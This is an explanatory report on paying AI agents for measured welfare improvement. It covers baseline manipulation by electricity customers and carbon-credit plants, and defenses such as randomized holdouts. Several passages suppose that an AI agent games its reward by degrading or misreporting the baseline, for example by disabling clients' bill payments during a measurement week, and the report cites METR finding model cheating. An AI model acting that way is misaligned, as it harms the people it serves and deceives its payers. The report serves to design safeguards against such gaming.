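# Randomized holdouts, independent forecasts and pre-committed baselines for AI agents paid by welfare improvement

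## Paying an agent for improving someone's welfare

A welfare payoff rewards an agent according to the measured welfare of the people it serves, minus a baseline. Here, an agent is an AI system that acts on people's behalf over weeks or months, for example by coaching them through an illness, searching for jobs for them or handling their bills. The payoff can be money that an insurer or a city pays to the company running the system, or the number that a developer trains the system to increase. In both cases, the payer wants to reward lift, which is welfare with the agent minus welfare without it. The baseline, B, is the number the payer subtracts to represent welfare without the agent. An agent can therefore raise its payoff as much by lowering B as by improving welfare by the same amount.

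In this report's running example, 10,000 people are eligible for an agent, and a questionnaire scores each person's welfare from 0 to 100. They would average 60 without the agent and 63 with it, so the true lift is 3 points. Individual scores vary far more. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average, is 20 points, so if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 80 without the agent. These figures are assumptions, but similar scales exist. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index turns five questions about the past two weeks into a score from 0 to 100, and *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a trial among working women, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. Three points is therefore a small gain for one person, though it adds up to 30,000 points if the agent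 serves everybody. The example assumes throughout that the score captures how well off people are and that the agent cannot talk them into higher answers.

### Improvement or level

A simpler contract would pay the agent for the level of welfare. But if the agent has any say in whom it serves, it can then earn more by choosing people who would do well anyway. Suppose it has room for one more person. Ana would score 85 without help and 86 with it, while Ben would score 40 without help and 50 with it. The agent would be paid for a score of 86 if it chose Ana and 50 if it chose Ben, even though its help would raise Ben's score by ten points and Ana's by only one.

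Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*. In their model, a payer chooses a formula, and a provider such as a hospital picks patients to maximize it. The provider can predict how each kind of patient would fare with and without treatment. They measure the harm as regret, which is the welfare gain from the best feasible choice of patients minus the gain from the provider's choice. If the formula is the average outcome of treated patients, regret can be arbitrarily large. The provider passes over sick patients who would benefit greatly from treatment but still have poor outcomes, and it may treat healthy patients whom the treatment harms. Their motivating case is New York, where the health department published surgical death rates. This gave hospitals a reason to pick the healthiest patients, and severely ill patients fared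 much worse.

Subtracting an estimate of each patient's untreated outcome stops the harmful treatments. But if the formula still averages over treated patients, the provider does best by treating only the kind of patient with the largest gain, because anyone else lowers the average. If the provider is paid for the total gain instead, it treats everyone who benefits, and regret falls to zero, provided that the estimate of the untreated outcome is right on average for each kind of patient. Wang and colleagues tried the formulas on records of 300 horses with colic, scoring survival as +1 and death as −1 and using a fitted model to estimate the unobserved outcomes. The gain per horse was zero under the level formula, 0.008 under average lift and 0.148 under total lift. A welfare payoff should therefore add up lift over everyone served.

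A provider that knows more about patients than the payer does can choose those who will beat the payer's estimate without its help, even if that estimate is right on average. On data from 7,264 stroke patients, the total-lift formula produced a gain of 0.025 per patient when the payer knew everything the provider knew. It produced a loss of 0.049 when the payer knew nothing about individual patients, and a loss of 0.064 when the payer knew only basic demographics. An AI agent that reads its clients' messages every day could have a bigger information advantage than a hospital, which is a good reason to assign clients to it rather than let it choose them.

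The harm this selection does in practice is less clear. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main US federal training program for the poor after 1982, local centers earned rewards for their trainees' employment and earnings shortly after training. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, surveyed the evidence on such schemes and found that they led to cream skimming (enrolling people who make the results look good instead of those who would benefit most) and did not raise the programs' average impact. Yet Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used data from an experiment on the program and found that the efficiency gains or losses from skimming were small. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) thought skimming might even have produced a slight gain, which is possible because the people who would do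 well anyway are sometimes also the people who gain most.

The centers' incentives were weak, though, because a center that hit its target received a larger budget for its next trainees but could not pay the money out as bonuses. Training an AI system directly on the payoff would probably create a much stronger incentive, so the job-training result offers little reassurance. Another finding by Heckman and colleagues is stronger evidence against level payments. The short-run outcomes that earned the reward were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to long-run impact. For example, good training can lead people into further schooling, which lowers their earnings for a while.

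There is still a case for the level payment. If the agent cannot choose its clients or influence the baseline, the baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change which action is best. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes this point for a doctor choosing among treatments for a given patient. The subtraction then only reduces the payment, from 63 points per person to 3 in the running example. A level payment also gives the agent no reason to harm people it does not serve, because their welfare never enters the formula. Paying for improvement leads to better selection of clients and makes the payment proportional to the help, but it also puts a baseline into the contract that is worth manipulating.

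### The comparison that nobody observes

A person's lift depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under other circumstances. If someone has the agent this month, nobody can observe the same month without it, so that person's lift can't be looked up. The job-training program paid on levels partly to get around this. Heckman and colleagues list the reasons: managers need feedback quickly while impact estimates take years, people dispute both the statistical methods and the politics of random assignment, and levels cost far less to compute.

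The cheapest substitute compares people with themselves before they had the agent. A trial by Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, shows how this can understate or overstate the agent's effect. They gave some of 486 US students six weeks' access to Flourish, a well-being app built around an AI chatbot, and kept the rest on a waiting list. Mindfulness held steady among students with the app and declined among those without it, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown no benefit. Loneliness fell in both groups, though faster with the app, so treating the entire fall as the app's effect would have overstated it. By week six the groups differed in positive feelings by a third of a standard deviation, which would be between 6 and 7 points in the running example. That effect size deserves some caution, because three of the six authors have ties to the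 company behind the app and the control students received no substitute activity.

Comparing people who take up the help with people who do not fares no better. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships and a control group about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, people who had followed the chatbot's advice showed larger gains in well-being than people who had not. But the same was true in the hobby group, and the two groups did not differ from each other. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. A payer who rewarded the gains of advice-followers would have paid for lift that the trial could not find. (The hobby group also talked to an AI, so the trial measured the lift of personal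 advice over small talk, and not over having no AI at all.)

Both trials avoid these mistakes by randomization, which means letting chance decide who gets the help. A coin flip is unrelated to a person's motivation, health or income, so the two groups differ on average only in the help they receive, and the average score of the group without help estimates what the other group would have scored without it. Some difference between the groups still arises by chance. The standard error is the typical distance between a random group's average and the average of the population it came from. It shrinks as the group grows. With a standard deviation of 20, the standard error for a group of 100 is 2 points, not much less than the 3-point lift.

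Randomization can estimate only average effects, not the effect on each person. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, but the second kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it. An agent paid for the average improvement would earn the same for either treatment.

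"Without the agent" is also ambiguous. It can refer to no-agent welfare, written Y0*, which is what a person's welfare would have been if nobody had ever deployed the agent to anyone. It can also refer to comparison welfare, Y0, which is the welfare of people without the agent in a world where the agent is operating and may affect them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value attained with no agent deployed, the same reference point as Y0*, to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. Y0 and Y0* differ whenever effects spill from one person to another, a problem that *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* describes for experiments on people who interact. For example, a job-search agent that fills a town's vacancies with its own clients leaves fewer jobs for everyone else, even if nobody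 intended that.

AI safety researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to penalize agents for side effects, measured as deviation from a baseline state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found that each simple baseline created its own bad incentive. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a toy sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. When the baseline was a world where the agent had done nothing, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt put it back afterwards, because the vase broke in that world. Resetting the baseline at every step fixed both problems, but harm that arrives late then becomes part of the baseline unless the designer projects it forward. A welfare payoff rewards improvement and does not penalize change as such, so the first two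 problems do not carry over directly, but the problem of late harm does. If a payer keeps updating B to current conditions, a decline the agent caused last quarter becomes this quarter's starting point.

### Where the credited points come from

For each person served, the payoff is

rate × (Y1 − B),

where Y1 is welfare with the agent. A point off B earns exactly as much as a point on Y1. Adding and subtracting the two versions of "without" splits the credited improvement into three parts:

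Y1 − B = (Y1 − Y0*) + (Y0* − Y0) + (Y0 − B).

The difference Y1 − Y0* is the true lift. Y0* − Y0 is degradation, the amount by which the agent's presence has lowered the welfare of people without it. Degrading the baseline means actually making those people worse off, or making people worse off before the agent starts, so that the lift looks larger. Y0 − B is misreporting or estimation error. Misreporting the baseline means recording a number below the comparison welfare, whereas honest error can be in either direction.

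In one example, welfare would be 60 if there were no agent, and people with the agent score 63. People without it have slipped to 56, and the recorded baseline is 55. The payer credits the agent with 63 − 55 = 8 points. Of these, 3 are real improvement (63 − 60), 4 come from degradation (60 − 56) and 1 comes from misreporting (56 − 55). At $10 a point, the payer spends $80 per person served and gets $30 worth of improvement, while everyone without the agent is 4 points worse off.

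Epidemiologists have a formal counterpart for the first two parts. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) divides a vaccine's total effect into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same population. The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in that population with unvaccinated people in a population with less vaccination. In the case above, the direct effect is 63 − 56 = 7, the indirect effect on people without the agent is 56 − 60 = −4, and the total is the true lift of 3. A comparison within one population measures only the 7. With vaccines, the indirect effect is usually thought to be protective, and many studies treat the direct effect as a safe lower bound on the overall benefit. Jia and colleagues showed in simulations that this bound can fail, for instance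 when transmission or fatality rises over time. An AI agent's direct effect could likewise overstate or understate its total effect. If its clients passed good advice on to their neighbors, Y0 would rise above Y0*, and the payer would credit the agent with too little.

Comparison welfare, Y0, is added once and subtracted once in the three-part sum, so it cancels. The agent is therefore paid more for lowering Y0 only if the baseline, B, falls too. Each of the three defenses works by changing where B comes from.

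A holdout is a randomly chosen group of people, or set of occasions, from which the designer withholds the agent. It is meant to prevent misreporting, because the payer can measure Y0 without relying on the agent's word. In the case above, an honestly run holdout would put B at 56 and the credit at 7. The baseline would still include the degradation, and the agent would have a new reason to cause it. If the agent serves 9,000 people and the holdout has 1,000, each point that one holdout member loses adds 9 points of credited welfare. The ratio of people served to people held out is the agent's leverage. Any effect of the agent on people in the holdout is interference.

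A reference forecast is a prediction, by a model other than the rewarded agent, of what people's welfare would be without the agent. It is meant to counter degradation, because an accurate forecast stays at 60 however far the welfare of the people without the agent falls, so the agent would be credited with the true 3 points. The forecast becomes less reliable with contamination, which is any influence of the rewarded agent on the forecast's inputs, training data or judgment.

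A committed baseline is a number, or a rule for computing one, that the payer fixes before the agent acts. It is meant to counter both degradation and misreporting, since nothing the agent does later can change a fixed number. But a fixed number also doesn't adjust for drift, which is a change in no-agent welfare from causes other than the agent. If the payer fixes B at 60 and a recession then lowers everyone's welfare by 5 points, an agent that adds 3 points leaves its clients at 58 and earns a credit of −2.

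## How those paid against a baseline have moved it

Before choosing among the defenses, a designer should list the ways the agent could move its baseline. For about twenty years, grid operators and carbon markets have paid companies to use less electricity or emit less greenhouse gas than a baseline. Some of those companies moved their baselines, either by worsening the conditions that set them or by misreporting those conditions. The companies gained from a higher baseline, whereas an agent paid for welfare improvement gains from a lower one, but the incentive is otherwise the same.

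### Electricity customers who inflated their baselines

Demand response programs pay electricity customers to use less when power is scarce. The payment depends on how far a customer's metered use falls below its baseline, which is meant to reflect its normal use. In a program that New England's grid operator started in 2005, the first baseline was a customer's average use in each hour of the day over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily, but excluded days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. Including those days would have lowered the baseline, and so the future payments, of a customer that really did cut back. But excluding them also let a customer keep its first baseline indefinitely by submitting a daily offer that the operator was almost sure to accept.

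Rumford Paper Company's mill in Maine used about 95 megawatts (MW) and normally got nearly all of it from its own generator. In July 2007, on a consultant's advice, the company cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during program hours on the five days that set its baseline, and bought replacement power from the grid. It expected this to cost $120,000 and to earn the money back within a week. It then ran the generator as usual and offered a reduction nearly every working day until early February 2008, almost always at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was nearly always higher, so the grid operator accepted and the baseline barely moved. Rumford collected $2.84 million and never reduced its consumption.

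The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, settled the case on March 22, 2013. Under its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud, and agreed to repay the money and pay a $10 million penalty. Because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million in all, only $200,000 more than Rumford had received.

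Lincoln Paper and Tissue, another Maine mill, did much the same on a smaller scale. It cut its generator's output by 3 MW during the five days, at a cost of about $10,000, and received $379,016 over the following six months. It also checked twice with the company handling its enrollment that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), dated August 29, fined Lincoln $5 million and ordered it to return the payments. The case ended with FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), in which Lincoln accepted a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. A separate FERC *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) fined the consultant behind Rumford's plan $1.25 million.

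Both mills first degraded the baseline and then misreported it. Their use of grid power actually rose during the five days, so a meter audit would have found nothing wrong. Once the generators were running normally again, the recorded baseline no longer matched normal use, and the daily offers preserved the mismatch.

An AI agent that manages people's bills could do something similar by switching off their automatic payments "during setup", while the payer is measuring baseline welfare. If late fees and worry lowered the average score from 60 to 57, the agent could switch the payments back on, return the score to 60 and earn credit for 3 points per person. That is as much as it would earn for the true lift in the running example, even though nobody is better off.

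Lincoln argued that its generator already counted as demand response, so the right baseline was what the mill would draw from the grid without the generator. It also argued that no rule defined normal operation. FERC replied that the procedure only required a customer to run its plant as it routinely would. To settle the same question in advance, a welfare contract should state that "without the agent" includes the apps, relatives and services that people already rely on, because people would still have these if nobody had deployed the agent.

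The New England operator responded in February 2008 by raising the lowest permitted offer from $50 to $121, so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. It had told FERC that redesigning the baseline itself could take more than a year.

A shorter measurement window did not stop participants from inflating the baseline. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Maryland, let companies measure a customer's reduction against its use in the hours around an emergency. One company, Enerwise, had enrolled the state authority that owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. Stadium staff testified that in May 2009 Enerwise told them to switch on everything they could before an event. Before a test that August, they turned on the stadium lights and air handlers, then powered them down 15 minutes before it began. They raised their consumption again before three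 real emergencies in 2010. On September 24, 2010, witnesses saw the lights come on right after PJM had declared an emergency, although the Orioles had no game that day.

This was degradation too, and it raised demand in the hours before the grid needed it lowered. PJM noticed and refused to use that baseline for the 2010 events, so nobody was paid for the lights. The stadium authority still met its commitment under another method. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (June 7, 2013) set a penalty of $780,000 against Enerwise, which neither admitted nor denied the violations. The penalty also covered Enerwise's registration of two backup generators that could not reliably run at the same time.

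These penalties did not end the practice. From 2017 to 2022, the industrial gas company Linde took part in a program in the US Midwest that computed baselines from the previous 45 days, normally leaving out days with accepted offers. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. Between December 2019 and February 2022, its periods of high consumption averaged 6.5 days, and its periods of low consumption, when it collected payments, averaged 41. From 2020, it also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity and released the distilled gases into the air. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde and its utility agreed to pay a total of $66.7 million, including a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the violations.

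### How common it was

Enforcement cases can't show how widespread a practice is, because regulators pursue only what they notice. In *Money for Nothing?*, Chen and Kleit (2016) looked for inflated baselines among all 71 participants, including colleges, hospitals and businesses, in a demand response program around Philadelphia between January 2010 and August 2011. A participant's weekday baseline was its average electricity use on the four highest-use days of the last five on which it had not been paid to cut back.

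This rule allows a kind of misreporting that needs no change in consumption. In the paper's example, a factory uses 100 MW on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 MW from Wednesday to Friday, when it assembles ships. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes from the steel days, so it is paid for a 40 MW reduction on each day it assembles ships.

Chen and Kleit had no data on consumption outside the paid hours, so they could not observe baseline inflation directly and used two indirect tests. In one, they found that baselines rose with participants' experience. The average baseline increased by 15%, while peak demand in the area grew by only 1–2%. Part of the link with experience comes from differences between participants, since larger customers may have taken part more. When Chen and Kleit compared each participant only with itself, the estimated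 effect of experience was about a tenth as large but still statistically significant, at roughly 0.9 MW per thousand hours of participation, on an average baseline of 11.8 MW.

The result of the other test is harder to explain innocently. On a cool day after a hot spell, a participant's baseline is higher than the electricity it would use anyway, so it can be paid for doing nothing. But electricity is also cheap on such days, so a customer responding to prices would rather make offers on hot ones. Newcomers avoided the cool days, while experienced participants were more likely to make offers on them. Chen and Kleit estimate that the switch came after around 500 hours of participation, or about three months. The timing is uncertain, because the coefficients from their other models imply a switch after fewer than 15 hours. But all the models show a switch in the same direction, which Chen and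 Kleit interpret as participants learning to exploit the baseline.

If that reading is right, a baseline that works in a pilot may get worse as participants gain experience. An AI agent trained on its payoff could gain the equivalent of years of that experience before it works with its first client.

### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Carbon markets have paid factories to destroy two potent greenhouse gases, sulfur hexafluoride and HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The baseline is the amount of gas that would have escaped if nobody had destroyed it, so a factory can raise its baseline by making more gas. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* puts the warming effect over 20 years at 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide for HFC-23 and 16,300 times for sulfur hexafluoride. A factory therefore earns thousands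 of credits for each tonne it destroys, and those credits are worth more than it costs to destroy the gas.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied three projects in Russia. Waste gas generation rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. In 2011, all three projects removed safeguards from their documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reported that output of the main product did not rise to match at two or more plants, which makes ordinary business growth an unlikely explanation. Kollmuss said in The Daily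 Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an earlier study of a different credit scheme, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that some plants in the same scheme had increased production during 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines, and received too many credits. But other plants received too few, and the errors may have canceled out, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Even if the totals balance, some of the payment still goes to the wrong plants.

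It is especially easy for a helpful agent to degrade the baseline, because the company can create a problem that it is then paid to solve. For instance, a health-coaching agent could let a prescription lapse and then earn credit for renewing it. If the payer assumes that the lapse would have continued without the agent, the whole recovery counts as improvement.

### What is known about AI agents

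There is little direct evidence on AI agents. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that one model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how cheating was scored. This is good evidence that a capable agent may raise its score without doing the task as intended. But METR was testing the model's ability, not paying it for improvement, so the model had no baseline to move.

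No published experiment appears to have tested an AI agent paid against a welfare baseline. Krakovna and colleagues came closest with toy worlds in which agents behaved differently depending on the choice of baseline, but they used the baseline to penalize side effects. The expectation that an AI agent would degrade or misreport a welfare baseline therefore rests on analogy with the companies above.

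The analogy probably understates the risk in some respects. Rumford's scheme needed a consultant to think of it and managers to agree, and the FERC settlement records that senior managers repeatedly questioned whether it was legitimate. If an AI agent earns more when it neglects its work during the baseline week, training will reinforce that behavior without anyone's agreement, whether or not the agent has any notion of a baseline. This would also be harder to punish, because FERC used e-mails and sworn testimony to show that Lincoln intended to deceive, and the company that runs an AI agent may have no such evidence if nobody there planned anything.

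But a payer has more control over an AI agent than a grid operator has over a paper mill. The payer can keep the agent switched off while measuring the baseline, or run copies of it in simulation and watch what they do. A researcher could also run the missing experiment in simulation, by having an agent serve simulated clients during the baseline week under two contracts, one that subtracts that week's scores and one that subtracts a constant. If clients fared worse that week under the first contract, the agent would have degraded its baseline.

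### A checklist

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any proposed baseline.

- **Who measures?** Enerwise submitted the data on its own customer's performance, and both Enerwise and Linde had a say in which baseline method applied to them. Check whether the agent, or the company running it, sends out the questionnaires, fills in missing answers or picks the formula. Any of these opens the way to misreporting, unless the payment is built so that an honest report earns the most.
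- **When?** The mills knew which five days would count, and the stadium had two hours' notice. An agent that knows the measurement window can make people worse off during it. An agent that can choose the window, as Chen and Kleit's factory does, can misreport without changing anything. The length of time a baseline stays in force matters too, because it determines how much a week of sabotage can earn.
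- **On whom?** All the companies above were measured against their own past or assumed behavior, which they controlled. If the baseline comes from other people, ask how the agent could reach them, for example through a shared job market, a family member or a service that both groups use. Ask also whether it can influence who ends up in the comparison group or who drops out of it.
- **What can the agent touch?** List everything the agent can do before and during measurement, and mark whatever could lower a score. Include the help people already have, which was the generator in the mills' case, and the problems the agent could allow to develop and later fix, as with the waste gas.

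## Withholding the agent at random

The Maine mills could change their baselines because the grid operator compared each mill with its own past. With a holdout, the baseline is the average score of randomly chosen people who don't have the agent. The agent doesn't supply this figure, and there is no baseline week in which it could distort the scores.

### Running a holdout

The payer first chooses whether to randomize people, households or occasions, such as weeks in which the agent stays off. People are the simplest choice. Households make more sense if their members share a bank account, because an agent that sorts out one member's bills also helps the others. Randomizing households makes the measured lift less precise, however, because people who live together tend to have similar scores. If scores within two-person households correlate at 0.3, the standard error of the lift rises by 14%.

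Withholding the agent on random occasions suits help whose effects end when the agent stops, but the effects of help with welfare often last longer. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, offered 121 of 254 people a single session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot that challenged their beliefs about a breakup, and could still detect a benefit about five weeks later. If an agent's help lasted like that, people would go on benefiting in the weeks when it was off, and the payer would credit it with too little. Conversely, if people forget how to handle their own bills because the agent does it, their weeks without it will go badly, and the payer will reward the agent for making them dependent. Withholding the agent from a fixed group of people from the start avoids both errors.

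The payer then sets the share of people held out, h, and how long to withhold the agent. When the payer measures can change the result a lot. After a week in the breakup trial, people offered the chatbot had improved 5.6 points more on a distress scale than people who only filled in surveys. After a month the gap was 2.6 points, mostly because the survey-only group had caught up. A payer who measured only at one week would have paid for more than twice the improvement found at one month. Measuring several times over the contract and paying on the average is safer.

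Next, somebody other than the agent or the company running it draws the assignment and stores the list. Everyone should fill in the questionnaire once before the draw, and the agent should stay off until afterwards. Otherwise the agent could switch off everybody's automatic payments in advance and then restore only its clients'. People stay in the group they were assigned to, so the payer should compare everyone assigned to the agent, including people who ignore it, with everyone assigned to the holdout. If only active users counted, the agent could raise its average by dropping clients who were doing badly. Cachia and colleagues followed this rule in their student trial, analyzing everybody offered the app regardless of how much they used it.

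Both groups then answer the same questionnaire at the same time, and the answers go straight to the payer. The payment is

rate × number served × (average score of those served − average score of those held out).

With 9,000 people served, a lift of 3 points and a rate of $10 a point, it comes to $270,000.

Withholding the agent at random removes ordinary misreporting. But the agent can still lower the baseline by making held-out people worse off, which a later section covers. It can also influence which of its clients answer and how they answer.

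### How many people to hold out

The measured lift is a difference between two averages, and each of them contains some random error. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the lift is

20 × √(1/number served + 1/number held out).

To tell a real lift from chance, researchers usually require the estimate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the agent had no effect, this would happen only 5% of the time. A real lift must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) to pass this test 80% of the time, so that is the smallest lift a holdout can reliably detect. The table applies this to the 10,000 people in the running example, with a true lift of 3 points.

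| Share held out | People held out | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable lift (points) | Payment at $10 a point, ± one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.40 | 1.1 | $150,000 ± $20,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.9 | $270,000 ± $60,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.0 | 5.6 | $297,000 ± $199,000 |

A 10% holdout would easily detect the 3-point lift, but a 1% holdout would miss it about two-thirds of the time. The smallest holdout that meets the 80% standard has about 360 people, or 3.6% of the total.

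The number of people held out matters much more than the share. Bode (2017), in *Randomized Control Trial Overview*, a presentation on electricity programs published by California's utilities commission, gives an example in which 2,000 participants, or 5%, are withheld, and notes that samples of that size effectively eliminate baseline error. More error would remain with welfare scores. With 2,000 people held out and 38,000 served, the standard error would still be 0.46 points, about 15% of the lift. A system with a million users could reduce the standard error to 0.2 points by holding out 1% of them.

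A payer doesn't strictly need to detect the lift, because errors in the payment cancel out over many periods if they can go either way. They stop canceling if the contract rules out negative payments. An agent with no effect would then be paid when chance made its measured lift positive and lose nothing when chance made it negative. On average, it would earn about $79,000 a period with a 1% holdout and $24,000 with a 10% holdout. A payer who can't collect money back should at least subtract negative results from later payments.

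Adjusting for the questionnaire that everyone filled in before the draw can reduce the error with little extra work. If people's earlier scores correlate with their later ones at 0.7, the adjustment cuts the standard error by 29%, about as much as doubling the number of people would. It also helps correct for an unlucky draw, which repeated measurement doesn't. If the draw happens to put unusually gloomy people in the holdout, they will probably still be gloomy next quarter, and without the adjustment the agent will be overpaid again.

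### How big a lift to expect

The 3-point lift is 0.15 standard deviations. Trials of AI systems have found both smaller and larger effects, and the larger ones mostly concern narrower outcomes.

After a week, the breakup chatbot's advantage was about half the standard deviation at the start of the trial, or 10 points in the running example. After a month it was a little under 5 points. (Menzel and colleagues report larger effect sizes, 0.70 and 0.26, because they divide by the spread of people's changes, which is smaller than the spread of their scores.) These effects are probably near the largest a payer could expect, because the trial measured distress about the breakup the chatbot discussed, and the control group had no conversation. The well-being app that Cachia and colleagues tested raised positive feelings by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks, or between 4 and 5 points, and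 by somewhat more after six. They found no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

The best evidence on overall well-being comes from a much larger trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Two to three weeks after talking to GPT-4o, people given personal advice scored 0.02 lower than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If one unit of the combined score is about one standard deviation, as is common for such scores, the difference is −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 0.8. Right after the conversation, the advice group had scored almost 2 points lower. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user made a difference of about 1 point at follow-up. Even a 50% holdout would not reliably detect a lift that small unless the analysis adjusted for earlier scores.

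These trials gave people something new. A holdout in a service people already use would be more like the experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group with the longer break, and people in that group socialized more in person. Some of them described asking friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

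A payer using a loneliness measure would therefore have recorded a lift of about −2 points and owed nothing. The result might not hold for all users, because the researchers recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, and those who would miss an assistant most probably refused. A payer who lets people volunteer for the holdout would have the same problem.

None of these systems worked for a person over many months, so an agent that finds its clients jobs might do far better. But on current evidence, a payer should size the holdout to detect a lift of 1 to 3 points, not 10.

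### Control groups in electricity payments

Demand response offers a precedent for basing payment on a comparison with randomly withheld participants. The standard method of California's grid operator, CAISO, estimated a customer's normal electricity use from ten earlier days, and it understated the reductions of residential customers. CAISO's *Baseline Accuracy Work Group Proposal* (2017) recommended adding a control-group option. Under this option, before a period when the grid needs customers to cut back, the company running the program randomly selects some participants to leave out. The grid operator then pays for the reduction, measured as the difference in use between them and the other participants.

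The working group compared methods on placebo days, which are days without an event that the analysts treat as if there had been one. Since nobody cut back, any gap between the baseline and actual use is an error. The analysts repeated the test hundreds of times with slightly different samples of customers. Amirebrahimi (2025), in *Proposal to Revise Demand Response Control Group Settlement Methodology*, reports the results for a home air-conditioning program run by the utility PG&E. On average, baselines from earlier days were 4% too low, baselines from days with similar weather were 3.4% too low, and the control group baseline was 0.4% too high. The control group baseline's typical error on a single day was 5% of average use, compared with 9% for earlier days and 10% for days with similar weather. A welfare payer can run the same test by measuring both groups for a month before switching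 the agent on, since any apparent lift in that month is an error.

Control groups have another advantage for an agent that works every day. Baselines built from a customer's own history need recent days without events, and these run out when events are frequent. *Comments on 5/13 call*, by a participant in CAISO's consultations, makes this point and adds that control groups avoid the problem because their members never respond to events. Similarly, an agent's clients soon have no recent days without the agent.

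Even so, Amirebrahimi reports that companies in California have rarely used the method for payment, if at all. He blames a rule that requires them to register control customers who are not in any program, which raises privacy problems. That rule hinders the use of matched control groups, which consist of outsiders with similar usage, but it doesn't explain why companies avoid holding out their own participants, who are already registered. Perhaps they don't want to give up reductions they could have sold. Texas is the better precedent, since control groups are the main method there for air-conditioning and thermostat programs, according to CAISO's working group.

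Matching users with similar non-users avoids withholding the agent, but it can give the wrong baseline. *Go for the Silver?* compared several such methods with randomized trials of electricity programs and found that they were systematically biased, some underestimating the effect and others overestimating it. The bias tended to be worse when customers had chosen to join. People who sign up for an AI agent have also chosen to join, and matching them on age and income would not account for their reasons.

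Two features of the California rules would be dangerous in a welfare contract. First, when CAISO (2018) asked federal regulators to approve the new methods, it also moved the job of calculating baselines to the companies that represent participants in the market, which puts the calculation close to the party that gets paid. Second, companies must show that their groups had similar usage beforehand, but they can choose the days they compare with few restrictions, as long as they use at least 20 from a 45-day period that ended a month earlier. If the groups still differ, the payment includes the difference.

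Amirebrahimi proposes to correct for such differences by scaling the payment by the ratio of the two groups' usage on ten earlier high-use days. This would make the estimate more accurate if everyone used electricity as they normally would. But it would also put participants' past usage back into the formula, so they could raise their pay by using more electricity on those days. A welfare payer can avoid this by adjusting only for scores from before the draw, when the agent was still off.

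### Checks before paying

A randomized design can go wrong after the draw, so the payer should make some checks before each payment.

One check is whether the groups were alike at the start. If 1,000 of 10,000 people are held out, the two groups' average scores before the draw should be within 1.3 points of each other in 95% of fair draws. A much bigger gap suggests that somebody tampered with the list. In a small trial, chance alone can make the groups differ. The groups in the breakup trial started with nearly equal distress, but the average time since the breakup was 15 months in one and 20 in the other. The payer should decide in advance which characteristics to adjust for, so that nobody can pick the adjustment that pays best.

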